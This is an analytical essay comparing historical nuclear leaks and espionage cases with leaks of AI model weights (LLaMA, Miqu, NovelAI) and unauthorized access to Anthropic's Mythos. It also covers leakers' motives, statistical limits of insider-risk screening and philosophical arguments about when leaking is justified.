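In 1943 American army codebreakers began studying encrypted Soviet diplomatic messages, in a programme later called Venona. Many of the messages turned out to concern spying, according to the NSA's *Venona Story* (2019). Information from the Americans led British investigators to Fuchs, but they had no evidence they could use against him until he confessed. On 1 March 1950 Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, sentenced him to 14 years, the most the law allowed. Goddard said he could only assume that Fuchs had not acted for gain, and spoke of "the depths of self-deception", according to *The Man Who Stole the H-Bomb*. Fuchs was released after nine years and flew to East Germany. Some people blamed British security, but the United States soon found spies at home too, and Senator Joseph McCarthy exploited the headlines, according to *What's the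 context?* (2020).

The evidence against Hall looked stronger. The Independent reported that a 1944 Soviet message gave his full name, age and father's trade. FBI agents questioned him for three hours in March 1951. He denied everything, and prosecutors never charged him.

The usual explanation for why Hall was not prosecuted is that a trial would have exposed Venona. According to Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, the army had shared the messages with the FBI on condition that it never make them public or use them in court. The Moynihan Commission's *The Cold War*, part of an official American inquiry into secrecy, also concludes that the government was evidently unwilling to expose Venona to prosecute Hall. The commission adds, however, that a Soviet agent, William Weisband, had already told Moscow about the programme. Officials still did not want the Soviets to learn how many messages they could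 read, but by then they were hiding Venona's existence mainly from the American public.

Secrecy may not have been the main obstacle to prosecution. In 1956 Alan Belmont, the FBI's third-ranking official, reviewed whether prosecutors could use the messages. According to the Schneirs, his main worries were that a judge would exclude them as hearsay and that they were full of gaps and cover names, though the cover names would have mattered less in Hall's case. Lindorff has another theory, that the Air Force was protecting Hall's brother Edward, one of its best missile engineers. The Air Force promoted Edward soon after the FBI interviewed him. The timing is suggestive, but Lindorff found no document in which the Air Force asked the FBI to drop the case.

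A comparison with Fuchs suggests a simpler explanation, that investigators needed a confession or a witness. Fuchs confessed, but Hall did not, and the courier who informed on other Los Alamos spies had never worked with Hall.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design or make atomic weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* explains. Unlike an insider's duty of secrecy, this rule applies even to private citizens who work something out at home.

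Morland was such a citizen. In *The Holocaust Bomb* (1999), he recalls that he first wanted a diagram of the hydrogen bomb for a slide show about the companies that made its parts. Then he read that the central design idea was still secret. He compared encyclopedia articles, including ones by Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who had both worked on the bomb, and found the text vague but the drawings basically right. He filled in the gaps over a few months. He hoped that publishing the result would show that bomb secrets were "a hoax" that insiders used to avoid listening to critics.

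*The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, accepted the article. The government offered to rewrite it without the restricted information, and the editors refused, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government then sued. The judge temporarily barred publication on 9 March 1979 and issued a preliminary injunction later that month (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*).

Judge Robert Warren compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe cherished rights, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes him. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. But a judge who compares only how bad the two mistakes would be could ban nearly anything that officials call catastrophic. Judges also have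 to ask how likely the catastrophe is, and the experts disagreed about that. In the sworn statements collected in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert called the article more accurate and detailed than anything in print, while another thought that anyone could derive its contents from well-known physics.

The case soon came to depend on whether the secret was already public. Morland regretted this, because it meant that his side was defending only the right to republish, and that no higher court would decide whether the born-secret rule was constitutional. But the argument was strong, because other people kept finding the same information. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that a Milwaukee newspaper had sent a reporter into the public libraries. Chuck Hansen, a Californian who researched nuclear weapons, set out the main ideas in a long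 letter to a senator. Officials classified the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper run by striking reporters, printed it. The government dropped the case. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979), and the magazine published the article unaltered in its November issue.

### Secrets that other people can work out

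The studios that sued over DeCSS were trying to suppress copies of one program. The government was in a worse position in 1979, because Hansen could still have written his letter even if officials had destroyed every copy of Morland's manuscript.

The lawsuit also helped to confirm what Morland had only guessed, since the government would hardly have sued over an article that was completely wrong. After the case ended, he read a partly declassified brief by his own lawyers, who had seen the secret evidence, and learned that he had one of the three main ideas partly wrong. He published a correction in December.

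Little harm seems to have followed. Morland notes that more than twenty years later, the same five countries were still the only ones acknowledged to have hydrogen bombs. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had told him that millions of people would suffer, published a retraction in 1984. North Korea tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb in 2017, but by then its physicists could read far more on the subject than Morland's magazine article.

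The original secrecy about the hydrogen bomb may still have been useful. Wellerstein describes a disagreement about nuclear secrecy that began soon after Hiroshima. Many scientists said that the only real secret had been that a bomb was possible, and that physicists in other countries could discover the rest. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the wartime project, aimed only to make rivals spend more time and money on getting a bomb. By that standard, secrecy about the hydrogen bomb may well have worked in the 1950s, but by 1979 it could not delay even an amateur for long.

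### The design is the cheap part

Wellerstein says most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. The wartime project spent about $2 billion, more than 80 per cent of it on the plants that produced this material and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos. A hydrogen bomb also needs a fission bomb to set it off, so anyone who wanted to use Morland's article would have needed a nuclear arsenal first. Morland and his editors agreed that any disarmament scheme would have to control materials, not information, and international inspectors do mostly track uranium and plutonium.

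Leaks that help a country produce fissile material can do more damage. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, took designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. He acted at first largely out of patriotism, after India's 1974 nuclear test, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years and a large industrial effort to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

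Model weights are more like plutonium than a bomb design, because anyone who copies them skips the expensive training stage and needs only the hardware to run them.

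## What happened when model weights leaked?

At least three companies have lost control of model weights. In October 2022 an intruder took image-generation models from NovelAI, a small subscription service. In March 2023 someone with a researcher's download link leaked Meta's LLaMA, and in January 2024 a customer's employee leaked a language model from the French company Mistral. None of the companies got its weights out of circulation. The models were weak by today's standards, and little harm has been traced to them, though few people have looked carefully.

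### A week from announcement to torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race with a new offering* (Wagner and Bass, 2023) presented it as Meta's answer to ChatGPT. Applicants filled in an online form, Meta decided case by case who got access, and the licence allowed only non-commercial use. According to The New York Times (2023), Meta released the model to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests for it.

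The leak came a week later, on Friday 3 March. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the smallest and largest versions on 4chan, in a thread where people tested how well chatbots could play characters. (The magazine dates the post to Thursday evening, but The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both put it on Friday.)

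Someone then submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) on LLaMA's official GitHub page. It was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and put the torrent alongside Meta's application form, apparently to mock the idea of applying.

Llamanon had mistakenly left an approved applicant's personal download link from Meta in the torrent. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, noticed it while waiting for the torrent to finish, he told The Verge in an interview he posted as shawwn (2023). The link still worked, and it delivered the files from Meta's servers about twenty times faster than the torrent. Presser publicized the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours.

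The log in Presser's download script, *llama-dl*, records the closure at 2:43 a.m. All four sizes of the model came to about 235 gigabytes, which delayed him by 75 minutes. By 3:58 a.m. he had copied the files to the hosting company Cloudflare and pointed the script there. Most hosts charge for every gigabyte downloaded, so sharing a popular model can cost thousands of dollars, but Cloudflare had a service with no such charge.

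The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had the official version, told The Verge that he had compared the two and they matched.

### How Meta responded

Meta defended its release strategy and told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but it wouldn't discuss the source of the leak. Guzman (2023) wrote in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that the company did not intend to give up open research.

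Meanwhile, Meta tried to remove the copies. Staff at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, received a takedown request and posted it publicly. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero invited Meta and the uploader to explain themselves. On 20 March, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's script. GitHub applied the notice to the original repository and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

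These repositories mainly let people download the weights from elsewhere. Removing them made the files a little harder to find but did not affect the torrent, which has no central host. Everyone who downloads a torrent can also upload it to others. The notice also relied on the doubtful assumption that copyright protects weights, which nobody tested in court.

In June, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak. Their letter was published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop them from passing the files on.

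Probably the senators' best question was whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on Meta's own computers. This would have let researchers question the model and run approved experiments without getting a copy of the weights, though some research would have been harder or impossible. The senators conceded in their letter that access to the full model allows testing that closed systems do not.

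Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and let the public download the weights. Businesses could use it for free, except for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which needed Meta's permission.

### Did the leak make Meta open?

Some people who share leaked models credit the LLaMA leak for Llama 2. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion about whether to remove Mistral's leaked model, one user told the others that Llama 2 "wouldn't exist" without the LLaMA leak. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Llama 2's training began in January 2023, before the leak, according to Meta's documentation. But without the leak, Meta might have restricted Llama 2 as it had restricted LLaMA.

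The best evidence for this is Goldman (2024), *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told her the demand for the leaked model had surprised the company's leaders. Developers wrote to them, including to Zuckerberg directly, saying Meta had to open-source it. The leaders debated this in weekly calls, and by midsummer Zuckerberg had decided.

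However, some people at Meta had wanted an open release before the leak. LeCun's team in Paris had a model called Genesis almost ready in early 2023 and asked to release it as open source. According to the Times, the legal and policy teams objected that dangerous people would use it and Meta would take the blame. Meta renamed the model LLaMA and gave it to researchers only.

That restriction was a departure from Meta's usual practice. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun first asked whether the company would publish its AI work, and he liked the answer. In November 2022 Meta openly released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, but withdrew the public demo after three days because it invented research papers and wrote offensive nonsense. LeCun said Meta had restricted LLaMA because of the abuse it received over Galactica.

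Meta also had business reasons to be open that had nothing to do with llamanon. It was behind OpenAI, and LeCun argued that outside developers would help it catch up. GZERO Media attributes the decision largely to fear of missing out. Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not depend on selling access to its models, so it lost less revenue by giving them away. It also would have known about much of the demand from the 100,000 applications, even without the leak.

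The leak did not give Meta the idea of an open release, but it may have helped the people who already favoured one. The lawyers had warned that the model would reach bad actors and that politicians would be angry. By June both had happened without seriously damaging Meta, which must have made the warnings less persuasive. This is an inference, and LeCun, the main witness for the leak's influence, had wanted openness all along. My best reading of the dates is that the leak brought an open release forward or made its terms more generous.

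The leak also did not commit Meta to openness permanently. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source as its models became more powerful.

### What is known about llamanon

No one has publicly identified Llamanon, and Meta has not announced that it found the person behind the name. Meta probably could have traced the leak. Presser expected that it kept a list of the links it had sent out and could look for the one in the torrent.

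He doubted that the leaker worked for Meta, since the company had been sending links to people outside it. An approved researcher would still be an insider. But the approval process wasn't demanding, and the senators called the vetting minimal, so someone could have applied in order to leak the model. Meta's remark about people circumventing the approval process could describe such an applicant, but it could equally describe anyone who used the torrent.

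Llamanon's motive is just as uncertain. The choice of thread suggests that Llamanon wanted to play with the model and let others do so. The pull request reads like a protest against gatekeeping, but somebody else may have written it. Without a statement from the leaker, nobody can confidently call the most famous leak of model weights ideological.

Presser explained himself in the notes to *llama-dl*, where he called "power to the people" an overused trope but said individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He also accepted a limit. Asked to imagine random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, he answered, "No, but we're not there yet", and he thought AI might become that dangerous within ten years.

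Presser had other motives besides his principles. He was impatient with the torrent, and he found the idea of outmanoeuvring Meta at two in the morning too tempting to resist. Like Andrew Bunner, who reposted DeCSS, he spread something that another person had already released. His argument depended on LLaMA being fairly harmless, so it would not justify spreading a dangerous model.

### Miqu, the leak that asked for attribution

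Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, people soon noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized".

Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but only about 44 gigabytes at 5 bits. The rounding makes the model slightly worse but lets it run on much cheaper hardware. Other users soon converted Miqu back to 16 bits. The converted file still lacked the precision lost in rounding, but ordinary training software accepted it, so people could fine-tune the model as well as run it.

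For a few days, nobody outside Mistral could be sure whether the model had been leaked. Mistral had released its first model by posting a torrent link with no explanation, so some users suspected it had released this one too. Then its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. He said it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly".

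Mensch also said the leaked copy carried a watermark. A developer can watermark a model by making small changes to it that hardly affect its output. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. Mensch didn't say how Mistral's watermark worked or whether the company had used it to identify the customer.

Mensch submitted a pull request to the leaker's page, titled *Might consider attribution*, suggesting that the uploader credit Mistral. The company didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the model. One user called the pull request the funniest of all time. Another was furious with people celebrating the leak, said the model was stolen, and argued that leaks would make companies less willing to share their work. In the other discussion, a user described keeping Miqu online as "a digital middle finger" to companies that lock such technology away, and another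 promised to upload it again if Hugging Face deleted it.

Mensch could be relaxed about the leak because the model was out of date, Mistral had a better one coming, and its customers were the kind of developers who would have resented a legal campaign. A company that had just lost its best model would probably have reacted very differently.

Mensch described the employee as "over-enthusiastic", which suggests neither money nor spite as the motive, but the employee has not publicly given a reason. Miqu is therefore a well-documented insider leak, but only possibly an ideological one.

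### The break-in at NovelAI

Unlike the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, the NovelAI leak required someone to break into a computer. In early October 2022, NovelAI launched an anime-style image generator, whose models it had built by training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on more images. Days later an intruder got into the company's code repositories, and a torrent containing its software and model weights appeared on 4chan. NovelAI confirmed the breach and said the intruder had taken proprietary software and source code.

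The leaker's motive is unknown here too. What makes the case useful is how thoroughly the weights spread. If two models descend from the same original, people can often combine them by averaging each weight in one with the matching weight in the other:

W = aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportion of each in the mixture. NovelAI's models and thousands of others descended from Stable Diffusion, so hobbyists mixed them and then mixed the results. Many of the popular anime-style models of the following year probably contained some of NovelAI's work. Someone who downloaded one under a new name might not have known this, and a search for exact copies of the stolen file would not have found these mixed models.

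Checking the motives of staff or customers would not have helped NovelAI, because the intruder was neither. The company needed better security against outsiders, whatever their motives.

### Two leaks and no thefts?

RAND counted one or two leaks of top models, LLaMA and Miqu, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. The report seems to treat leaks separately from theft, since it says that closed weights can get out "through theft or leakage" but counts only thefts. Llamanon apparently had a valid download link and Miqu's leaker worked for a customer, so both cases would count as leakage.

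People differ on whether to call an insider's leak a theft. Prosecutors called Joshua Schulte's leak of CIA hacking tools a theft, although he was an insider. By that standard, at least the Miqu leak looks like a theft.

The NovelAI leak is harder to leave out, because the intruder had no authorised access. Perhaps the report did not count it because the company's statement mentioned software and source code but not weights, or because the report covered general-purpose AI and NovelAI's leaked image models were specialised. Either reason would be defensible, but "no confirmed theft" would then cover much less than a reader might suppose.

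It is also debatable which models count as top ones. CyberScoop reported that LLaMA matched or beat much larger closed models on benchmarks, including Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak and moved well ahead. The case for Miqu is weaker, since it approached GPT-4 on a single test when GPT-4 was already ten months old. That could be why RAND treats the second leak as only arguable.

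These counts cannot include thefts that stayed secret, as Schulte's might have if WikiLeaks had published nothing. A developer that discovered a theft might also choose not to announce it.

### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, several news outlets reported that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's original report. A few members of a private Discord chat had started using the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data.

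The group had access to Mythos as a service but did not have its weights, so the model was not leaked, despite the headline. They could send it requests and read its answers, but they could not copy it, train it to drop its refusals, or keep using it once Anthropic shut them out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies so they could fix their software before attackers got similar tools. David Lindner, a security executive, said this probably gave thousands of people access and thought a breach was bound to happen. He also said, without giving evidence, that if a Discord group could get in, China already had.

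The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks, and it still had access when Bloomberg published. So a developer can also lose control of a service for a while. But it can end the access when it finds out, whereas Meta could only ask websites to remove their copies.

### What people built with LLaMA

Hobbyists spent the first weekend after the LLaMA leak getting it to run on cheaper machines. Analytics India Magazine reported that even the smallest version needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory at first, more than home computers normally have. People then quantised it to fit on one mid-range gaming card. One user ran the largest version on a single data-centre chip, rented for $1.50 an hour. According to Mondaq, others got the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook.

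On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that runs quantised models on ordinary processors. It became one of the standard tools for running AI models at home. Meta also benefited. Zuckerberg said that June that outsiders' work now let the company run its own versions of LLaMA with far less computing power.

People with permission to use LLaMA did some of the most influential work that followed the leak. In March, Stanford researchers who had obtained LLaMA from Meta in the approved way fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, for less than $600. The result, Alpaca, behaved much more like ChatGPT than the original did.

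Even so, the leak let more people use such work. Alpaca's successors included Vicuna, whose developers respected Meta's licence by publishing only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these differences to LLaMA's weights to get a working model. Approved researchers could do this legally, and everyone else could do it with the torrent. VentureBeat argued that the leak, not Meta's own release, first gave developers around the world full access to a model of this quality.

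Companies were more careful, as they had been with DeCSS. Zuckerberg said no reputable company was trying to put LLaMA into its products, because Meta had been clear that the licence did not allow it. For businesses, the important date was therefore 18 July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 with a commercial licence.

Stella Biderman, who directs the research group EleutherAI, worried that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make companies less willing to share models. Meta instead became more open. Other companies may have become less willing to share without saying so, since companies rarely explain why they decide against sharing a model.

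### Predicted harms and documented ones

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to "get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each one that spread widely gave somebody another chance to discover a dangerous ability. The senators listed fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations among the possible harms.

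Others expected less trouble. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists whom The Verge quoted that week, said people had been predicting a wave of malicious use of language models for some time and that there didn't seem to be any documented cases. (They didn't count students cheating or websites full of AI spam.)

The evidence of actual misuse is thin. The senators mentioned that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also noted that LLaMA would write a letter from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, but this does not show that anyone had used it that way.

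*'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023) gives the most detailed account. Siegel found that within about two weeks of the leak, 4chan users had adapted LLaMA to produce antisemitic conspiracy theories and violent stories. His evidence is mostly screenshots the users posted themselves, and some of these users had used Character.AI, a public chatbot service, instead of the leaked model. He feared such bots would radicalise people but did not identify anyone they had radicalised.

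The most vivid example came from Stanford, but it did not involve the leak, because the university built its chatbot on LLaMA weights that Meta had shared willingly. A researcher there got the chatbot to explain how to dispose of a body and to support Hitler's views, according to a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald. He told colleagues that releasing it was like leaving "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". Stanford took the demo offline.

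None of these accounts names a person who lost money or suffered physical harm because of the leaked model. This might be because few criminals bothered with it. LLaMA took some skill to run and was roughly as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI already sold access to. A spammer would have gained privacy and freedom from OpenAI's rules, but not much additional ability.

Another possible reason for the lack of documented victims is that nobody could see the misuse. OpenAI can check its records if it suspects a customer of fraud, but a person who runs a model at home leaves none, and nobody can tell from a scam email which model wrote it. The lack of documented victims is still some evidence that the harm was small, since a very large wave of fraud would have been hard to miss, but it is very weak evidence against ordinary fraud on a modest scale.

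Meta's later releases make the effects even harder to separate. In November 2024 Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama, but by then Meta had been giving away better models for more than a year. Anyone could legally download Llama 2 from 18 July 2023, about four and a half months after the leak, so people who wanted a model like this had little need of the leaked one from then on.

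## Why do people leak on principle, and would their reasons cover model weights?

People who release restricted technology on principle usually give one of four reasons: knowledge should be free, the public must learn of wrongdoing, nobody should hold a monopoly, or a community deserves the tool. John Gilmore posted a research paper because he thought the NSA had no right to suppress it. Edward Snowden wanted people to know what their government was doing. Theodore Hall feared an American monopoly on the atomic bomb, and Jon Johansen said he wanted to play DVDs on Linux.

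Of these reasons, philosophers take exposing wrongdoing most seriously, but it hardly ever requires leaking model weights, because documents expose wrongdoing better. The most serious argument for leaking weights is the one against monopoly, though some of its premises looked doubtful in 2026.

People who leak on principle often also have a grievance or want admiration, as the workplace quarrels of Snowden and Joshua Schulte suggest. An angry person can still have a good argument, so the arguments need to be judged separately from the people who make them. But an employer trying to predict leaks has to know what motivates people, and the evidence on that is limited.

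### Where the belief in free code comes from

The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman's *Coding Freedom* (2013) draws on more than seventy life histories and her fieldwork among free-software developers in the early 2000s, mostly in San Francisco and in Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a version of Linux. These developers enjoyed reading and improving each other's code, and came to feel that restrictions on it were wrong. Few had started with a political theory. Many later learned to defend that feeling as a matter of free speech because of the lawsuits over DeCSS and the arrest in 2001 of a Russian programmer whose employer sold software for unlocking e-books.

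Coleman's work explains how people come to hold the principle sincerely, but it doesn't show that they leak. The Debian volunteers she studied gave away their own work and were strict about licences. Newcomers had to show they understood copyright and the project's ethics before joining. Her subjects were also a self-selected group from one period, so they can't provide an estimate of how many engineers at an AI company think the same way.

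### What moved Americans who spied or leaked

The US government has better data on spies. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the Defense Department, examined 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. Coders read published sources and recorded each person's main motive and any lesser ones. The table gives the most common main motives, along with recognition, as a percentage of the people who began in each period.

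| Main motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44 | 63 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 22 | 18 | 35 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| Ingratiation (pleasing someone) | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause before the United States. The category covers both a convinced communist and someone helping their parents' home country, and the figures do not separate the two. Taylor and Snow (2010) sorted American traitors' motives into money, ideology, disgruntlement and ingratiation, and thought ideology was becoming less important. Herbig's figures instead show divided loyalties becoming more common, but this is partly because her later cases include leaks, export violations and other offences as well as classic spying.

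Recognition was almost never the main motive, but it grew from 2 per cent of all the motives recorded for the earliest group to 13 per cent for the latest. People seem to want recognition in addition to something else. About a third of the earliest group had more than one motive, compared with two thirds of the latest.

Only seven of the 209 were leakers. Herbig left out Snowden because no court has tried him. Five of the seven objected to something they saw at work, five enjoyed acting as experts, and three wanted to help people they sympathised with. Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer at Guantánamo Bay, acted most clearly on principle. The Supreme Court had ruled that the detainees there could challenge their detention, but the Pentagon would not release their names to lawyers. In January 2005 Diaz printed a list of all 551 names, hid it in a Valentine's Day card and posted it to a civil rights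 lawyer in New York. At his sentencing he still believed that the government had treated the detainees illegally, but he was ashamed of having sent the list anonymously.

Lawrence Franklin, an Iran specialist at the Pentagon, had more mixed motives. He passed secrets to two pro-Israel lobbyists because he thought the White House was not taking Iran seriously enough. He also wanted a job on the National Security Council, and asked one of the lobbyists to put in a good word for him.

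Seven cases are far too few to support a general theory, and they are not a representative sample. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department, which identified 14 suspects and indicted none of them. Researchers can study only the few leakers whom prosecutors convicted, and these may have been clumsier or angrier than the rest.

Researchers also depend heavily on what leakers say about themselves. Herbig warns that spies tend to view their past intentions generously after they are caught, and prefers evidence from the time of the crime. Shamai Leibowitz, a translator who gave a blogger transcripts of FBI wiretaps on the Israeli embassy, blamed his "idealism and misguided patriotism" in a letter to the judge. He may have meant it, but he was awaiting sentencing and had good reason to present his motives as noble and express regret.

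Wilder (2017) gives a more psychological explanation in *Why Spy Now?*, published in the CIA's own journal. On this account, people leak when a personality problem such as narcissism coincides with a personal crisis and an easy opportunity. The internet makes all three worse, partly because admirers online can tell a resentful employee that leaking would serve the greater good. The account may fit many leakers, but Wilder deliberately excludes "heroic" spies to focus on self-serving ones, so we can't use it to estimate how often a leaker is mainly principled.

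### The critical path to an insider's attack

Security staff want to spot a leaker beforehand, and many use a model that Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, set out in 2015. Risk builds up in roughly this order:

1. A person arrives with predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, a record of breaking rules, or friends in a hostile group.
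2. Stress at work, at home or over money puts pressure on these weaknesses.
3. The person starts to behave in ways that worry colleagues.
4. The organisation ignores the signs or reacts so badly that it makes matters worse.

Shaw and Sellers use Chelsea Manning as an example. She had long-standing psychological difficulties, was friends with hackers, and was unhappy in the army. She posted a video from inside a secure facility on YouTube. A supervisor had recommended discharging her, but the army sent her to Iraq. After she had a violent outburst and was demoted, the army took away her weapon but let her keep her access to secrets.

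The percentages behind the model mean little without a comparison group. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92 per cent of the insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave a foreign government secrets, and 80 per cent of offenders had already come to their employer's attention. But plenty of loyal employees have also had a poor review or a row with a colleague, and nobody searches their files for warning signs. Shaw and Sellers themselves say that the field's ability to predict harmful acts is "not well established".

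The model fits a principled leaker less well than a disgruntled one. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", which hardly allows for someone who thinks the matter through calmly and decides that secrecy is wrong. Their list of predispositions includes any earlier contact with groups that pose a risk to the organisation. A nervous security officer at an AI company might count the open-source community as such a group, though many of the company's best engineers learned their trade there.

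The last stage of the model is probably the most useful. Shaw and Sellers describe a dismissed chief information officer who hacked his former company years later and said that its security staff had humiliated him. An employee who already has doubts about their company's secrecy might react the same way to an accusation.

### Why a good test would mostly flag innocent people

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, one of whom would leak its weights. It gives everyone a test that catches 80 per cent of leakers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The test will probably catch the leaker, which counts as 0.8 correct flags on average. It will also flag 5 per cent of the other 999, or about 50 innocent people. The share of flags that are right is

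0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 49.95) ≈ 0.016

or roughly one in 63. The test is not a bad one by the standards of psychology. It does poorly because leakers are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else swamps them.

Real leakers may be much rarer. According to Taylor and Snow, fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. At that rate, the same test would flag about 5,000 innocent people for each leaker tested, and about one in 6,250 people flagged would be a leaker. The rate counts only known traitors, so the true one is presumably higher, and nobody knows the rate for AI companies.

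A second test would narrow the list of suspects but miss the leaker more often. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about one in five of the people who failed both tests would be the leaker, but the leaker would have a 36 per cent chance of passing at least one. The mistakes wouldn't be independent, though, because someone who looks resentful on a questionnaire will often look resentful to an interviewer too.

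A company could reasonably respond to a flag by quietly checking whether the person had copied unusual files. Treating all 51 people as suspects would be foolish, because it would wrong 50 of them and could give some of them the kind of grievance the test was meant to detect.

### When is a leak justified?

Philosophers who write about leaking deal mostly with government secrets, and they disagree about how much a leaker may decide alone. Delmas calls government whistleblowing "political vigilantism" because the leaker breaches state secrecy to challenge how the state uses its power. Delmas still thinks a leak can be justified if the leaker acts with restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and discuss.

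Rahul Sagar sets stricter conditions in *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?* He argues that the information must clearly reveal wrongdoing that poses an immediate and serious threat to the public interest. The leaker must try in good faith to limit the harm, and must come forward by name so that others can judge whether they are disinterested. Most people who have leaked model weights would fail on that last condition alone, because they have stayed anonymous.

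Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Leaks* that governments keep some secrets for good reasons and others for bad ones, and that citizens have to tell these apart before they can judge a leak. He considers whistleblowing necessary but warns, in a passage quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Talking Points*, that a whistleblower may be after profit or publicity. Walzer reports in the Institute's *The Secret Sharers* (2018) that the political scientist Peter Feaver finds him too ready to defend whistleblowers.

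William Scheuerman argues in *What Edward Snowden can teach theorists of conscientious law-breaking* that people who break the law on principle must make political, moral and legal claims, not just appeal to conscience. But he doesn't think Snowden had to submit to an American trial to show respect for law. In *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance* (2014), he points out that no independent global court existed to hear Snowden's legal claims, and concludes that the Obama administration should have shown Snowden clemency.

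Leaks of state secrets trouble Sagar largely because the leaker overrides officials whom voters chose, directly or indirectly. Unless a government has restricted the model by law, this concern does not apply to an employee who leaks an AI company's secrets, because voters did not choose the company's management. But the employee still wrongs the company, and leaked weights affect everybody, and the employee has no more of a mandate than the company does.

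### Could weights expose wrongdoing?

Someone who wants to expose an AI company would nearly always do better to leak documents than weights, because documents reveal more about the company's conduct and an editor can redact them. *A justification of whistleblowing* requires a disclosure to be informative, truthful and backed by evidence, and to reveal an injustice that its victims don't know about. A file of weights contains no claims, so it can't be truthful or false. If a company knowingly sold a model that helped people make biological weapons, publishing the weights would prove little about what the company knew, and would give everyone the dangerous model.

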